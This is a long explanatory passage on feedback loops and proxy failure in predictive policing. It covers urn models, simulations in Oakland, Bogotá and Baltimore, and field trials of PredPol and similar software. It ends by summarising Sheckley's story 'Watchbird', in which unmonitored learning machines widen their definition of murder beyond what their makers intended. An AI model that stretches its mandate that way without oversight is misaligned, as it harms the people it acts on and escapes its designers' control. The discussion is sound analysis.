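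Suppose first that the two areas have the same crime rate. The urn changes only on days when the officer makes a discovery. If 60 of the 100 balls are red, the officer goes to A 60% of the time and makes 60% of all discoveries there. The next ball added therefore has a 60% chance of being red, and on average the share of red balls stays the same. The patrols do not tend to return to an even split, even though the crime rates are equal.

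Luck can still move the share, especially early on, when each new ball makes a big difference. As the urn fills up, the share settles at a value drawn at random from a beta distribution, a probability curve for numbers between 0 and 1. Its shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it held one of each, every final split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly every patrol to A. If it held 60 red and 40 black balls, A's final share will usually be between 50% and 70%. A longer crime history makes the outcome more predictable, but it also ties the outcome more closely to any imbalance in that history.

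PredPol's own formula may behave similarly. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which Chapman and colleagues ran the formula on invented, randomly scattered crimes. Clear hot spots had formed after 48 simulated days, but none formed when the researchers removed the feedback. Semsar and colleagues caution that the hot spots could also have come from a shortage of police, since officers could go to only ten areas at a time.

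Now suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the aim is to match patrols to crime, A should get 10/21 of them, or 47.6%. When A's current share of the balls is x, the chance that the next new ball is red is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

When x is 50%, this chance is 47.6%, which would be the right place for A's share to stop. But when x reaches 47.6%, the chance falls to 45.2%, and when x is 40%, it is 37.7%. Because the chance is always lower than A's current share, that share keeps shrinking until, in the long run, every patrol goes to B. This happens because B's slightly higher crime rate is in effect counted twice. It produces more discoveries per visit, and those discoveries bring more visits, which lead to further discoveries.

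However, this may take a very long time. On a typical path, the number of red balls grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. If the urn started with 100 of each, A would still get about 40% of the patrols after 16,000 more discoveries. The split changes faster when the software discards old crime records, as PredPol does after a year, because recent discoveries then make up more of the data.

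### How far public reports tame the loop

Discoveries are rarely the only data a police force has. When residents also report crimes, the force learns about an area even on days when the officer is somewhere else. Suppose the force gives reported and discovered incidents equal weight and residents report crimes at the true rates. A day's patrol in A then adds an average of 0.10 red balls, half from discoveries and half from reports, and 0.055 black balls from reports in B. A patrol in B adds 0.05 red balls and 0.11 black ones. The split settles when the share of red among the new balls equals the share of red in the urn:

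x = (0.10x + 0.05(1 − x)) / (0.155x + 0.16(1 − x))

This simplifies to x² − 22x + 10 = 0, whose only solution between 0 and 1 is 11 − √111, so Area A gets 46.4% of the patrols instead of the correct 47.6%. With discoveries alone, it would eventually get none.

Ensign and colleagues give a general formula for the long-run share of the area with less crime:

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ)

Here λ* is the correct share, and κ is a ratio. The numerator is the sum of the two areas' rates of reported crime, multiplied by the weight on reports. The denominator is the difference between the areas' discovery rates, multiplied by the weight on discoveries. In the example, κ is 0.105/0.005, or 21. A rougher approximation later in the paper would give 45.5%, which overstates the error.

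The same formula applies to the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded drug incidents. Using Lum and Isaac's data, Ensign and colleagues estimated that these areas had 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, so the area with more drug use should get 56.7% of the patrols.

| Weight on reported incidents | Share for area A (correct: 47.6%) | Share for Oakland's busiest area (correct: 56.7%) |
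|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 59.9% |
| 94% | 47.5% | 56.9% |

The last row is probably the most realistic for crimes with victims. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of the crimes that reach the police, and officers at the scene report about 6%. If discoveries are weighted at only 6%, the feedback loop shifts almost no patrols. As Ensign and colleagues note, reports do not remove the distortion entirely, but their formula suggests that it can become too small to matter. The danger is much greater for drug and weapons offences, which police mostly discover themselves.

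Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn. They started it with the number of drug incidents in police records, 609 for the busiest area and 379 for the next, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day to imitate software with a limited memory. Over 1,000 simulated days with discoveries alone, the busiest area's share converged to 100%. They then compared the busiest area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 recorded incidents but an estimated 2.36 incidents of drug use a day. The busiest area's share again converged to 100%, although the correct share was 61.0%.

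The researchers then replaced the urn with PredPol's formula and ran 300 simulations of a year each. The patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the correct values. Adding reported incidents to the data did not fix this, so the formula may be less stable than the urn calculations suggest.

### Correcting for where officers went

Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to discard some discovered incidents, especially from the areas officers visit most. When an officer discovers a crime, the force draws a second ball from the urn and adds a new ball for the visited area only if the second ball is the other colour.

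Suppose the officer spends 900 days in A and 100 in B, and finds a crime on 10% of days in either place. The raw records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, although the areas are equally dangerous. The correction discards 90% of the incidents from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each.

This works for any patrol split. If A gets a share x of the patrols, the chance that a day adds a red ball is x × λ_A × (1 − x), and the chance that it adds a black ball is (1 − x) × λ_B × x, where λ_A and λ_B are the crime rates in A and B. The x(1 − x) cancels when one is divided by the other, so new red and black balls arrive in the ratio of the crime rates.

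A force could also keep every discovery and divide it by the area's share of patrols. In the example, 90/0.9 and 10/0.1 both come to 100. Survey statisticians use the same method, known as the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people were more likely than others to be in a sample. It wastes no data, but estimates for rarely visited areas will vary widely, because a single discovery in an area that gets 1% of the patrols counts as 100. Neither version works for an area that officers never visit.

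The force should not discard reported incidents in this way, because they come in regardless of where the officer goes. Ensign and colleagues' method for mixed data thins out only the incidents that officers discover, and gives full weight to reports from the area the officer did not visit. In their simulations, the corrected urn settled at the true split. PredPol's predictions kept fluctuating around the true split after its input was filtered the same way.

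The urn results depend on the assumptions that officers discover crimes and residents report them at rates that match the actual crime rates, and that patrols do not deter anyone. If patrols prevented crime, officers would have less to discover in the areas they visited most, which would weaken the loop. If officers searched harder in areas that the software had marked as dangerous, the loop would be stronger. In the model, the force also chooses areas at random in proportion to past crime, whereas PredPol sends officers to the highest-ranked boxes, which favours the leading areas more heavily.

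Another assumption is that each area's share of the police should match its share of the crime. As with Harcourt's argument about profiling, a different split might prevent more crime if people in one area respond more to patrols than people in the other.

### When the software uses only reported crime

Brantingham and Mohler, who both helped develop PredPol's model, reply to this criticism with Valasik in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). They say that most place-based systems forecast offences such as burglary and robbery, which mainly come to light because the public reports them. They accept that a loop might still be possible, but say it would send officers to places where residents were calling for help.

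This is a good answer to the urn model, which assumes that reports match crime. If they do, removing discoveries from the data removes the feedback loop. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated what happens when some districts report a smaller share of their crimes than others.

The researchers used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, from the first half of 2014. Across the city's 19 urban districts, between 5% and 18% of residents had been victims of crime that year, and between 13% and 33% of the victims had told the police. The researchers generated six years of artificial crimes to match each district's population and share of victims. They then deleted crimes at random until the share left in each district matched its reporting rate in the survey.

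Next they trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of these data and used it to predict crime for 189 days. Each day it chose the 50 highest-risk one-kilometre squares as hot spots, covering about 5.7% of the city. When the model had data on every crime, it gave each district about the right number of hot spots. When it had only the reported crimes, it gave Usaquén 20.4% of the hot spots it should have had and Kennedy 126.1%. Usaquén had the most victims per head and the lowest reporting rate, while 28% of victims in Kennedy went to the police.

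These errors are large, even though Kennedy's victims were only about twice as likely as Usaquén's to report a crime, because the ranking magnifies them. Suppose a square in Usaquén has 0.6 crimes a day and a square in Kennedy has 0.3. At the two districts' reporting rates, the police hear about 0.078 crimes a day in the first square and 0.084 in the second. The Kennedy square ranks higher although it has half as much crime, and if the cut-off falls between them, the Usaquén square gets no extra patrols. In the simulation, a square in the district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed on average 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot.

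To correct for differences in reporting, Akpinar and colleagues divided each prediction by the district's reporting rate. This brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the true number, but it often chose the wrong squares within a district, because it multiplies every prediction in a district by the same amount. In Usaquén, each reported crime would count as nearly eight, so a square where two victims called the police could outrank a more dangerous one where nobody did. A full correction would need a reporting rate for every square, and no survey is large enough to provide that.

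A simple moving average of past crimes produced much the same errors as the aftershock model, so the errors come mainly from the data. A police force could at least look for suspicious records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of areas that otherwise have similar crime records. This can identify places to examine more closely, but it does not estimate how much crime is missing from the records.

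The errors did not simply favour rich districts over poor ones. Usaquén is among Bogotá's wealthiest districts, while the districts with too many predicted hot spots included middle-class and working-class areas. Reporting patterns are not simple in the United States either, where a study cited by Akpinar and colleagues found that victims were most likely to report an assault when both the victim and the attacker were Black.

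The Bogotá simulation has no feedback loop, because its patrols change neither crime nor reporting. Low-reporting districts get too few patrols every day, but the shortage does not grow. Real patrols could affect reporting in either direction. Akpinar and colleagues cite evidence that people are less likely to report crimes after officers have stopped or questioned them. Residents of a heavily patrolled area might then report fewer crimes, and the area would lose patrols, which is the reverse of a runaway loop. If patrols made residents trust the police more, reports and patrols could rise together.

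Akpinar and colleagues also point out that when a patrol deters burglars, fewer burglaries are recorded, so the software may move the patrol elsewhere because it was working. This could happen even if victims reported every crime.

### Three hundred simulated days in Baltimore

Most of these studies test whether predictive policing is biased compared with a perfect allocation of patrols. A police department that gave up the software would probably go back to ordinary hot-spot policing, which uses simpler maps of past crime and can produce its own feedback loops. Semsar and colleagues therefore compared the two methods in a simulation of Baltimore that used the city's real crime records and covered 300 days from January 1, 2019.

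The simulation tested PredPol's formula against two hot-spot maps, one based on the past month's crimes and the other on about a year's. Each method ran in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the offences (all crimes or only aggravated assaults), and whether the data included public reports as well as police discoveries. Each officer had a 50% chance of detecting any given crime in their neighbourhood, so two officers would detect 75% of crimes and seven about 99%. Extra officers add very little once a neighbourhood has several, which limits the feedback loop in a way the urn model does not.

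On average over the 300 days, PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. In five settings, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods' average shares of the police, and in six it had the smallest gap in police relative to crime. It spread patrols most evenly across individual neighbourhoods in six settings.

But PredPol also tended to get worse over time. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each method's results got worse during the simulation.

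| What got worse | PredPol | One-year map | One-month map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality between neighbourhoods | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Racial gap in share of police | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Share of crimes detected | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Inequality between neighbourhoods also grew fastest under PredPol in most settings. By the last day, the one-year map was the most accurate method in six of the eight settings. Semsar and colleagues acknowledge that a longer simulation might have reversed the overall ranking. They stopped at 300 days because, after that, changes in the real pattern of crime would have become hard to separate from the effects of feedback.

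The direction of the bias depended on which crimes were in the data. When PredPol used only aggravated assaults, its patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods over time. When it used all crimes, they shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and most of the neighbourhoods it over-policed most often (those whose share of the police exceeded their share of the crime) were White, including Mount Vernon and Canton. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations, so the result does not show that White residents generally bore the heavier burden. But because the bias changed direction with the data, Lum and Isaac's findings on drug crime in Oakland cannot be used to predict which group will be over-policed in another city or for another offence.

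Some of the apparent improvements in racial fairness were probably temporary. In every setting where the gap narrowed, patrols had started out favouring one group's neighbourhoods and were moving towards the other's. If the simulation had run longer, they might have opened a gap in the opposite direction. Semsar and colleagues also found that the loop did not strengthen steadily, whereas it does in the urn model. A change in where people reported crimes could draw patrols away from an old hot spot, and inequality would fall for a while before growing again around the new hot spot.

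The comparison between methods is more reliable than the fairness scores. Semsar and colleagues treated Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so if past policing had inflated the records for Black neighbourhoods, a method that matched patrols to those records would look fair. They also used the same 40% reporting rate everywhere, which excludes the problem of uneven reporting that Akpinar and colleagues found in Bogotá. The simulation used crimes that had already happened, so its patrols could not prevent any of them.

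## What field studies of predictive policing found

Suppose a patrol map predicts a burglary on a certain block tonight. An officer parks there for twenty minutes, and no burglary happens. The prediction may have been wrong, or the parked car may have deterred a burglar. Crime records look the same either way, so a police department can't judge its software by counting how many predictions came true.

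Suppose one program flags 1,000 blocks, 10 of which would have a burglary without patrols, and patrols prevent four of those burglaries. A worse program also flags 1,000 blocks, but only six would have a burglary without patrols, and patrols prevent none. Both programs end up with six burglaries on their flagged blocks, although only the first prevented any.

Researchers can get around this problem in two ways. The first is to check predictions only against places that no officer visited. This measures accuracy, but not whether patrols prevent crime. It can also make the software look less accurate than it is if officers choose which predictions to act on, because they will probably skip the blocks they think are safe. The second is to randomly choose which days or districts get the software's patrols, then compare total crime. This measures prevention, but only relative to what the police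 did on the other days or in the other districts. Both methods usually rely on recorded crime, so patrols can still distort the results by changing what residents report or what officers notice.

### The Los Angeles and Kent trials

Mohler and colleagues used both methods to test PredPol's formula. On 58 days in early 2013, the software and a police analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift in two police areas of Kent, in south-east England. The analyst spent three to four hours a day on the task, mainly studying where prolific offenders and their associates lived and worked. Patrol officers saw neither set of boxes. In Maidstone, 9.8% of the target crimes happened in the software's boxes and 6.8% in the analyst's. In Sevenoaks, the figures were 6.8% and 4.0%. Randomly placed boxes would have contained about 0.1%.

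In the Kent test, the software's predictions were more accurate than a skilled person's, and both were far better than chance. Nobody acted on the predictions, so the test is not evidence about crime prevention or proxy failure.

The Los Angeles trial ran in three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. It targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Each day an analyst and the software drew separate maps, and a random number generator chose which one officers received. The maps looked alike, and neither the officers nor their commanders knew that there were two kinds. Officers decided how to police the boxes marked on the maps and how much of their spare time on duty to spend there.

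Most accounts of the trial quote one result, a 7.4% fall in crime from patrols based on the software's maps. That figure is not the difference between software days and analyst days. The paper's crime counts show almost no such difference:

| Division | Crime inside the software's boxes, on software days | Crime inside the analyst's boxes, on analyst days | Crimes per day in the whole division, software days | Crimes per day in the whole division, analyst days |
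|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 6.4% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| North Hollywood | 3.4% | 1.6% | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Southwest | 3.9% | 2.2% | 8.4 | 8.4 |

The 7.4% comes from a regression, which fits a straight line to the relationship between patrol time and crime:

crimes in a day = division's usual level + β × minutes of patrol in the boxes

On software days, there was about one fewer crime for every 1,000 minutes of patrol (β = −0.00098). Officers spent about 620 minutes a day in the boxes, which works out to 0.6 fewer crimes a day, or just over four a week, in a division that would otherwise have had about 58 a week.

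The trial randomized which map officers received, but not how long they spent in the boxes. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer, and burglaries generate calls, so days with more crime would tend to have less patrol time there even if the patrols deterred nobody. Patrol time also rose during the trial in two of the divisions. If crime was falling there over the same months for some other reason, the drop would have appeared in the regression as an effect of the patrols.

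Both problems should affect analyst days too, yet the slope on those days was only about half as steep and not statistically significant. But the difference between the two slopes is smaller than its standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance). In their 2018 paper, Brantingham and colleagues accept that the data are too imprecise to show that crime fell more with the software's maps than with the analysts'.

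A 7.4% fall is also surprisingly large. When officers in Southwest were using the analyst's map, only 4.7% of the division's target crimes happened in the boxes the software had chosen. Even if patrols had prevented all of those crimes, the total would have fallen by less than 5%, so a 7.4% fall would also require them to deter crime outside the boxes. Mohler and colleagues think this can happen because an offender who sees a patrol car may avoid committing crimes for several hours. Studies of hot-spot policing find benefits in nearby streets, but this would be a large spillover from about ten hours of patrol a day.

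The trial was also too small to rule out a real advantage for the software. If its maps reduced crime by 7.4% and the analysts' maps by 3.5%, as the regressions imply, software days should have had about 4% less crime than analyst days. They had about 1% less, and chance alone would typically move the comparison by around 3% in either direction. The trial gives some support to the idea that patrolling high-risk boxes reduces crime, but it doesn't establish that the software's maps prevented more crime than the analysts' maps would have.

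The Los Angeles trial also does not show that the aftershock formula caused the software's extra accuracy. The analysts mostly placed their boxes where crimes had recently occurred, and their predictions were about as accurate as a simple map of the past week's crimes. The software used a full year of records, and its boxes barely moved from one day to the next. A map of the past year's crimes might have done nearly as well, but the trial did not include one.

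Two of the paper's seven authors co-founded PredPol, three sat on its advisory board, and the other two worked for the police forces in the trial. The paper discloses these ties. Official summaries have described the software more favourably than its founders did. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, describes the 7.4% as a statistically significant difference from patrols based on analysts' predictions. The trial found no such significant difference. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, part of a research database at George Mason University, classes the study as very rigorous and the practice as effective.

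### Who was arrested in Los Angeles

Brantingham and colleagues used the same trial to ask whether the software led to racially biased arrests. They compared arrests of Black, Latino and white people on software days and analyst days, and found that each group's share did not differ significantly. The total number of arrests in each division was also about the same on both kinds of days.

Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled, from 169 on analyst days to 326 on software days, adjusted for North Hollywood's smaller number of software days. Arrests of Black people in the boxes rose from 82 to 182, of Latinos from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32. The rise was steepest for Black people, but the differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). With so few arrests, the test could have missed a moderate racial difference.

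The researchers attribute the extra arrests to higher crime in the software's boxes. Arrests per recorded crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill. This is reassuring if residents reported the crimes. But if officers discovered some of them while patrolling, recorded crimes and arrests would have risen together, and the ratio would not have shown the extra enforcement.

A more basic limitation is that a comparison with analysts cannot detect a bias that the software and the analysts share. Suppose that fair policing of an area would lead to 40 arrests of Black people in every 100, but both the software and the analyst send officers to places where the figure is 60. The trial would find no difference between software days and analyst days, and therefore no bias, although both maps are biased by 20 percentage points. This could easily happen, because the software and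 the analysts drew on the same department's crime records and the same officers made the arrests.

The trial could not detect a slow feedback loop either. Software days and analyst days alternated at random, and everything officers recorded went into a shared database. If a software day added misleading records about a street, the analyst would see them the next morning. Any distortion would build up on both kinds of day, so the difference between them would stay small. Semsar and colleagues also note that the study did not look at where patrols would concentrate after years of use. Most arrests would not have affected the software's later maps, because its input was burglary and vehicle crime.

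The arrest study therefore does not measure how much crime the patrols prevented. Its only evidence on proxy failure is that replacing an analyst's map with PredPol's did not obviously change the racial mix of arrests within a few months.

### Patrolled boxes and abandoned boxes

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) compares PredPol boxes that officers were told to patrol with similar boxes that they were not. The study covers an unnamed American jurisdiction with more than a million residents. Until November 20, 2019, the day-shift maps there used records of aggravated assault, robbery, car theft, theft from cars and reports of gunfire. The police then added residential and commercial burglary, which changed the locations of some boxes. PredPol's system kept calculating the old boxes in the background, but officers no longer saw them.

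Jabri compared crime in old-formula boxes while officers were receiving them with crime in a comparison group of old-formula boxes that were no longer on the map. The comparison accounted for each box's usual level of crime, its recent crimes and changes over time in each district. The official in charge said that the timing of the switch was essentially random, and officers had little reason to notice it.

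Patrolled boxes had roughly 30% fewer serious property and violent crimes, or about three fewer per 1,000 boxes per shift, against an average of 9.3. The estimate combines the two kinds of crime, so it doesn't show how much of the fall was in property crime. The larger area that included the eight surrounding boxes had 4.8 fewer crimes, against an average of 25.3, so the patrols apparently did not move crime into the surrounding boxes.

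The effect is small in absolute terms. Each district had 24 boxes per shift, so a reduction of three per 1,000 means a district's day-shift patrols prevented about one serious crime in the boxes every two weeks. The patrols may still be worthwhile, since officers were supposed to visit the boxes only between calls.

The design has weaknesses. Jabri had no data on where patrol cars went, so the estimates measure the effect of telling officers to patrol a box, whether or not they did. The patrolled period began in May and the comparison period ended in March, so the results depend on how well the model accounts for seasonal change. Jabri also compared boxes just above the software's cut-off with boxes just below it, and serious crime was again lower in the patrolled boxes. Jabri did not have PredPol's actual risk scores for this check and had to estimate them.

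Reports of gunfire, by contrast, rose by a little over 0.5 per 1,000 boxes, compared with an average of just under 0.5. Officers may have heard shots themselves, or residents may have been more willing to call when a patrol car was nearby. Recorded traffic incidents also seem to have increased, although that result is only marginally significant.

These opposite changes are rare field evidence about feedback loops. PredPol used reports of gunfire as an input, so patrols generated some of the data that would send them back to the same boxes. But serious crime fell by at least five times as much as gunfire reports rose, so patrolling a box probably lowered its future score on balance. If the software had relied on traffic offences, patrols might have raised the score instead. Jabri notes that the direction of the feedback depends on which offences a department feeds into the software.

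To test for racial disparities, Jabri calculated a ratio for each group:

change in arrests caused by the patrols / arrests expected without them

If patrols changed the number of arrests in a set of boxes from 10 of Black people and 5 of white people to 10 and 4, the ratios would be 0 and −20%. The results for serious violent crime followed this pattern: arrests of white people fell, while arrests of Black people did not change detectably. The gap was only marginally significant in the boxes, but clearer when Jabri included the surrounding boxes (p = 0.019). For burglary and car theft, arrests may have fallen for both groups, with no clear disparity. Arrests in traffic incidents shifted towards Black people, possibly because arrests of Black people rose.

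Jabri suggests that officers enforce the law more unequally inside predicted boxes. This fits the traffic results well, since officers have a lot of discretion over whom to stop. The violent crime results could also be explained by the patrols deterring more white offenders than Black ones. Arrest figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Jabri's results may be consistent with those from Los Angeles because the two studies make different comparisons. Brantingham and colleagues compared two ways of choosing where to patrol, while Jabri compared patrolling a box with leaving it alone. If directed patrols widen racial gaps however the police choose the locations, Jabri's method can detect the effect. In the Los Angeles comparison, the effect would occur under both methods and cancel out.

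Of all the studies of PredPol, this one most directly addresses crime prevention. It is also somewhat relevant to proxy failure, because serious crime fell, as the police wanted, while a harm that the software did not measure may have grown.

### Fewer than 100 matches in Plainfield

Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people, paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol but hardly used it. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) took advantage of this to test the software's accuracy. The software made 23,760 predictions for the city between February 25 and December 18, 2018. Patrol records showed officers in only 129 of the predicted places at the relevant times, and the department said even those visits were coincidences.

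The Markup left out 129 predictions and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports. A prediction counted as correct if somebody reported a crime of the predicted type in the predicted place during a shift of 11 hours and 15 minutes. To allow for imprecise addresses, the journalists used boxes 600 feet across instead of 500. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5%, matched a reported crime. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, which the software grouped together, and 0.1% for burglary.

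There were almost no patrols, so the misses can't be explained by patrols having deterred crimes. Some misses may have been crimes that nobody reported. But even if victims had reported only half of all crimes, and the unreported crimes were as easy to predict as the reported ones, the success rate would still have been below 1%.

However, a success rate near 100% was impossible. The software made 80 predictions a day, but Plainfield had only 336 reported crimes of the predicted types in 297 days, just over one a day. If every one of those crimes had matched one prediction, the success rate would have been 1.4%. Because the shifts overlapped, some crimes could match two predictions, which would raise the maximum to about 3%.

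The rate in Los Angeles was not much better. On software days, officers there received about 8,700 boxes, and 81 target crimes happened in them, or about 0.9 per 100 boxes. Jabri's boxes had almost exactly the same rate. Those boxes were also easier to get right because any of several offences counted. As with gunshot alerts, a low success rate is normal when the harm is rare.

A more informative measure compares the share of crimes that happened inside the software's boxes with the share of the city the boxes covered. At any given moment, the boxes for robbery and aggravated assault covered about 2% of Plainfield, and 20 of the 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults (14%) happened inside them. The burglary boxes covered a little over 3% of the city and contained 8 of the 116 reported burglaries (7%). The software was about seven times as good as random guessing for robbery and assault,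 but only about twice as good for burglary. The Markup's description of the software as "slightly better than blindly throwing darts at a map" is fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault.

But random guessing is too easy a benchmark, because crime is so concentrated. The Markup cites a study in Seattle in which half of all reported crime happened on 4.5% of the city's blocks. Picking those blocks would be about eleven times better than chance. A fair test, which The Markup did not run, would compare Plainfield's predictions with a map of the previous year's crimes, using the same number of boxes on the same days and the same scoring rules. If the map predicted as many crimes, the department would have gained nothing by paying for the predictions.

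Ana Lalley, the police chief of Elgin, Illinois, another former customer, wrote in a 2019 thesis that many officers thought their own predictions were similar to the software's. PredPol's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who described a robbery 10 feet from a predicted location. About one robbery or assault in seven happened inside a matching prediction box, so a few such stories were inevitable and are little evidence of whether the software was worth buying.

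The Plainfield analysis measured how accurate the predictions were. Because the department did not send patrols in response to them, the analysis cannot show whether patrols would have prevented crime or whether the proxy would have failed once police acted on it. Accuracy would matter more in a city that did follow such predictions. The criminologist David Weisburd told The Markup that sending police to places where no crime would have happened can itself do harm, because any encounter with the police can go badly.

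### Shreveport and Philadelphia

Other trials of different software were even less conclusive. In 2012 the police in Shreveport, Louisiana, used a predictive model to direct patrols against property crime in three districts, while other districts used ordinary maps of past crime. NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, funded the study and reported that property crime did not fall significantly more in the districts with the model than in the others.

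The evaluators suggested three reasons why the trial detected no effect. It had too few districts, and crime there varied too much from month to month, to detect a realistic effect. The police did not carry out the programme as planned. The theory behind the programme may also have been wrong. Only the last reason would count against the idea itself, and the trial can't separate it from the other two. The trial does provide evidence on crime prevention. It also tested whether a forecast is more useful than a simple map, a question left open in Los Angeles, but the evaluators concluded that the answer was still unclear.

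*The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) compared ways for police to use crime predictions. It randomly assigned 20 police districts to four conditions. In the first, officers only learned where the software predicted crime. In the second, a marked car patrolled those places, and in the third, an unmarked car did. The remaining districts carried on as usual.

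Violent crime did not differ between the groups, but property crime was 31% lower where marked cars patrolled. Jerry Ratcliffe stressed how small the numbers were at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025). The 31% difference amounted to three fewer crimes over three months in three patrolled grid squares. That implies roughly ten expected crimes, and a count of ten often varies by three by chance.

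Reviewers classify this experiment differently. CrimeSolutions rates it "No Effects", while a systematic review presented at the same workshop lists it as having reduced property crime. Both readings are defensible because the reduction was large in percentage terms but based on very few crimes. The experiment is weak evidence that a visible police car prevents some property crime. It doesn't show whether the software chose better places than an ordinary crime map would have, because no group of districts sent cars to places chosen another way.

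Small prediction areas make field trials of predictive policing hard to run. The software's main appeal is that it tells officers which block to visit, but a single block has so few crimes that a department may need years of data to see whether the visits helped. A trial with larger areas would give clearer statistical results, but it would test a less precise kind of patrol.

None of these place-based trials tested whether more optimisation pressure makes the results worse. Such a test would require a department to vary the pressure at random, for instance by sending officers to the top 5, 20 or 80 boxes on different days, and to measure crime in a way that did not depend on the patrols. A null result like Shreveport's is therefore not evidence of a Goodhart effect. The closest a field study came to finding one was in Chicago, where *Predictions put into practice* examined a watch list of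 people and found more arrests for shootings and no reduction in victimisation.

### What reviewers make of the evidence

Youngsub Lee, of University College London, and colleagues conducted the systematic review discussed at the National Academies workshop. They found 161 studies of place-based prediction that reported numerical results. Only six had tested an intervention in the field to the standard they required. The other 155 applied algorithms to old data, which can show whether a forecast would have been accurate but not whether acting on it would have prevented crime.

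The six studies do not include the Los Angeles trial, and several have little to do with products like PredPol. One concerned traffic crashes. Another, the 2008 study with the clearest fall in crime (19.8%), used emergency calls and officers' opinions to choose its hot spots. Mohler and colleagues describe it as a test of what police did at hot spots, with ordinary patrols in the comparison areas. Its result supports better police work at known hot spots, but it does not show whether an algorithm should choose them.

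Florence and colleagues (2011) show how much the choice of measure matters. They studied a programme in which hospitals shared data about violent injuries to help the police and others decide where to act. Hospital admissions for violence fell from 7 to 5 per 100,000 people in the area with the programme, while they rose from 5 to 8 in the comparison areas. Over the same period, police records of woundings rose from 54 to 82 per 100,000 in the programme area and from 54 to 114 in the comparison areas. An evaluator with only the police figures for the programme area would have concluded that violence there had increased by half. Police figures from the comparison areas would have shown that the increase was smaller than elsewhere, but not that hospital admissions had fallen. The hospital figures are better evidence of prevention because they don't depend on whether a victim tells the police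 or how an officer classifies the injury.

Lee concluded that predictive policing can reduce crime, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to outweigh the concerns about it. He also thought that success depended heavily on matching the response to the prediction. That seems right, but the six studies differ so much that it is closer to an informed judgement than a finding.

Ratcliffe was more favourable, arguing that critics should compare the software with what police would otherwise do. In the past, that often meant a sergeant sending extra officers to places that seemed crime-prone. Such hunches are biased too, and nobody can inspect them. But a department could also replace the sergeant's hunches with a simple crime map, so their flaws alone don't settle whether it should buy the software. Ratcliffe described a Swedish study in which past crimes alone predicted future crime well, though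 adding other data improved the accuracy.

Two reviews from July 2026 do little to change these findings. Jillian Snider's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, calls predictive policing promising if departments use it carefully and confirm that it works. Snider regards its most transparent forms as a natural extension of hot-spot policing, which has some of the strongest evidence in criminology. But evidence for patrolling hot spots doesn't necessarily apply to software that picks them differently. The Los Angeles and Shreveport trials tested whether the software added any benefit, and neither showed that it did.

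The British Home Office's review, *The predictors of police demand* (2026), covers 62 British papers and 49 factors associated with higher or lower demand on the police, such as deprivation and population density. It looks for associations and states that its data cannot establish causes. A police force could use the review to estimate future demand, but it is not evidence about crime prevented or about proxy failure.

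## How the definition of a harm can widen: the thought experiment of "Watchbird"

None of the field trials tested how hard a policing system could be pushed before it started doing damage. Fiction can't supply that evidence, but it can show how the damage might unfold. In *Watchbird* (1953), the American science fiction writer Robert Sheckley imagined flying machines that prevent murder. The story describes the machines' instructions in enough detail for a reader to work out which instruction caused each disaster.

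### How the watchbirds work

In the story, scientists discover that most murderers give off unusual brain waves and glandular secretions just before they kill. Their first detector is too big to move. Some police stations try a smaller one, but officers can't reach the scene in time. Seven companies therefore build the detector into a metal bird that patrols from the air and gives attackers an electric shock.

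An engineer named Macintyre lists five conditions built into the circuits. In paraphrase, they are:

1. The purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is an act of violence in which one living organism breaks, mangles, maltreats or otherwise stops the functions of another.
3. Most murderers show certain chemical and electrical changes.
4. Some murderers do not.
5. Data that fit the second condition can identify those others.

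The goal is fewer murders, and the bodily signal is the proxy. Using the signal alone, the birds could stop an estimated 70% of murders. To prevent the rest, the engineers add learning circuits, which search for new kinds of evidence that fit the written definition. Each bird sends what it learns to all the others. Nobody monitors the network, and the birds return to the factory only once a week for a check-up.

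The definition covers far more acts than the signal does. A butcher killing a pig fits the second condition, but presumably doesn't give off a murderer's brain waves. The loose wording does no harm as long as the birds rely on the signal, but the learning circuits lead them to judge acts by the definition instead. Similarly, in Robodebt, averaging income caused much less trouble until the department removed the officers who checked the results.

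### From murderers to motor cars

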